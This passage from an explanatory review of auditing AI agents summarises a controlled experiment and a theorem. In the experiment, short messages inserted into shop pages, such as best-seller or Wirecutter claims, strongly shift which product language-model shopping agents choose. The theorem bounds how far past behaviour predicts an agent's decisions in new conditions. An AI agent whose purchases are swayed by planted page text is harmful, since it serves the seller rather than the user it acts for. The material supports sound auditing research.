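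An auditor who has only logs could apply the design to deployed agents, and Jiang and Colditz intend it for that use too. But its exposures are the agent's own actions, so even if curiosity does lead to probing, an auditor looking for driving inputs would still need to find out what in the extra files caused the probing.

### Shopping agents in a controlled experiment

Experimenters who control the inputs can answer that kind of question. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built software that alters a web page before an agent reads it. They asked agents based on 17 language models to choose between two similar products in an online shop. The main experiment combined 50 product pairs with 10 short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", which the software added to the first product, the second or neither. They ran more than 80,000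 trials across all their experiments.

At first, the products kept their prices and ratings from the shop's catalogue. The researchers then selected pairs with equal ratings, and finally also set the prices in each pair equal. The table shows, for four of the models, how many percentage points each attribute added to the chance that the model would choose a product.

| Model | Cheaper, ratings may differ | Cheaper, ratings equal | Originally cheaper, ratings and prices now equal | Added message, ratings may differ | Added message, ratings and prices equal |
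|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 75.5 | −9.0 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.8 | 75.1 | −3.6 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | 20.4 | −10.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.2 | 93.2 | −4.6 | 1.4 | 9.7 |

In a log, a preference for cheaper products might come from anything that cheap products have in common. Controlling the inputs lets experimenters isolate the effect of price. When they made the prices equal, the preference for the originally cheaper product largely disappeared (third column of results), so the agents had been responding to the price itself.

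A higher rating raised the chance of selection by 34 to 81 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. Product order also affected choices, and one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, almost always chose the first product shown. The effects on people who faced the same choices were much smaller, ranging from 4 points for order to 9.9 for the added message, the only effect statistically distinguishable from zero.

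The effect of price on GPT-5's choices tripled when ratings were equal, so an auditor working from logs cannot describe it with a single response coefficient. One sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget", could make price dominate the choice and suppress the effects of the other attributes. An auditor who did not measure such sentences would find different coefficients for different groups of users, even though the model had not changed.

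The wording of the messages also mattered. Two of the ten cited expert approval, and the one that named the review site Wirecutter had the largest effect of all ten. An auditor who recorded only whether a page mentioned an expert would have missed the difference between the two.

The experiment covered only one kind of decision, with two options and no images, and Cherep and colleagues caution that the exact effects may not transfer to richer settings. An agent might also recognise the shop as a test. Still, the experiment isolates individual inputs far better than either cohort study does.

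### Two world models with the same record

Logs and experiments both describe an agent only in the conditions observed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far such observations determine what the agent will do in new conditions. They represent the agent by a world model, a set of causal rules linking its decisions to outcomes. The agent's "beliefs" are the probabilities that follow from those rules. This is a mathematical description of the agent's behaviour and may not match how the software works.

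In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Let *Z* be 1 if a patient's blood pressure is good and 0 otherwise. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly. The AI now has to treat patients who also take a second drug that sets *Z* to 1. The table shows which treatments lead to recovery.

| Patient type | *Z* in the records | Observed conditions | Second drug, world model 1 | Second drug, world model 2 |
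|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B only | A only |
| Recovery rate | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Both world models fit all the records. With the second drug, an AI that uses the first model would choose B, and one that uses the second model would choose A. The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never good in the records. An observer has no data on how these patients respond when *Z* is 1.

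The same reasoning gives a bound. In the worst case for B, none of the patients whose *Z* was 0 recover with B and all of them recover with A. The smallest advantage that the AI could expect from B is therefore

*P*(*Y* = 1, *Z* = 1; B) − [*P*(*Y* = 1, *Z* = 1; A) + *P*(*Z* = 0; A)]

where *Y* = 1 means recovery and the letter after the semicolon is the treatment. Here this is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Exchanging the treatments gives −0.8 as the smallest advantage of A. The AI might therefore expect B's recovery rate to be anywhere from 40 points lower than A's to 80 points higher, and the observer cannot rule out either choice.

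If the first expression were above zero, the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose A. This would happen if patients with good blood pressure made up more than two thirds of the records, instead of two fifths, and their recovery rates stayed the same. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is exact, meaning that whenever it fails to rule out a decision, some world model that fits the records would make that decision the better choice. Their full theorem also covers an AI that receives further information about each patient.

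The result rests on several assumptions:

- Causal rules without feedback loops can represent the agent's behaviour.
- The agent is right about what each decision leads to in the observed environment. The paper calls this grounding.
- The agent chooses whatever it expects to give the best result, and the observer's data include the measure of success it uses.
- The observer knows what follows from every possible decision, which requires the agent to have tried them all.
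- The agent knows what has changed, in this case that the second drug sets *Z* to 1.

Bellot and colleagues show that relaxing some of these assumptions widens the range of possible behaviour without making it unlimited. For example, if the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. But if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, both bounds fall to −1 and past behaviour rules out nothing. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range.

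### Predicting new decisions and finding current drivers

The theorem concerns what an agent believes and what it will do in new conditions, whereas an auditor looking for drivers wants to know which inputs change the decisions in conditions that the log covers. The two medical world models imply the same best treatment for the same inputs throughout those conditions, so the same inputs drive the decisions under either model. The theorem therefore does not make those drivers ambiguous, although hidden inputs and feedback still can.

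The theorem does limit how an auditor may use a correct list of drivers. A regression on logged enquiries could not predict how a rent model would treat a surge outside the logged range. The theorem extends this limit to capable agents that choose the best action they can. It applies even to an observer who knows the effect of every decision, and an auditor with incomplete logs usually knows less than that.

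An auditor should also record what the operator tells an agent about its environment. In the medical example, a message about the second drug could make the AI switch treatments even though its software had not changed.

The difference between what an agent believes and what drives its decisions also matters for fairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent believes a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to another group. But an auditor may be able to tell from records whether group membership changes the agent's decisions, if the records include group membership and the other inputs that matter.
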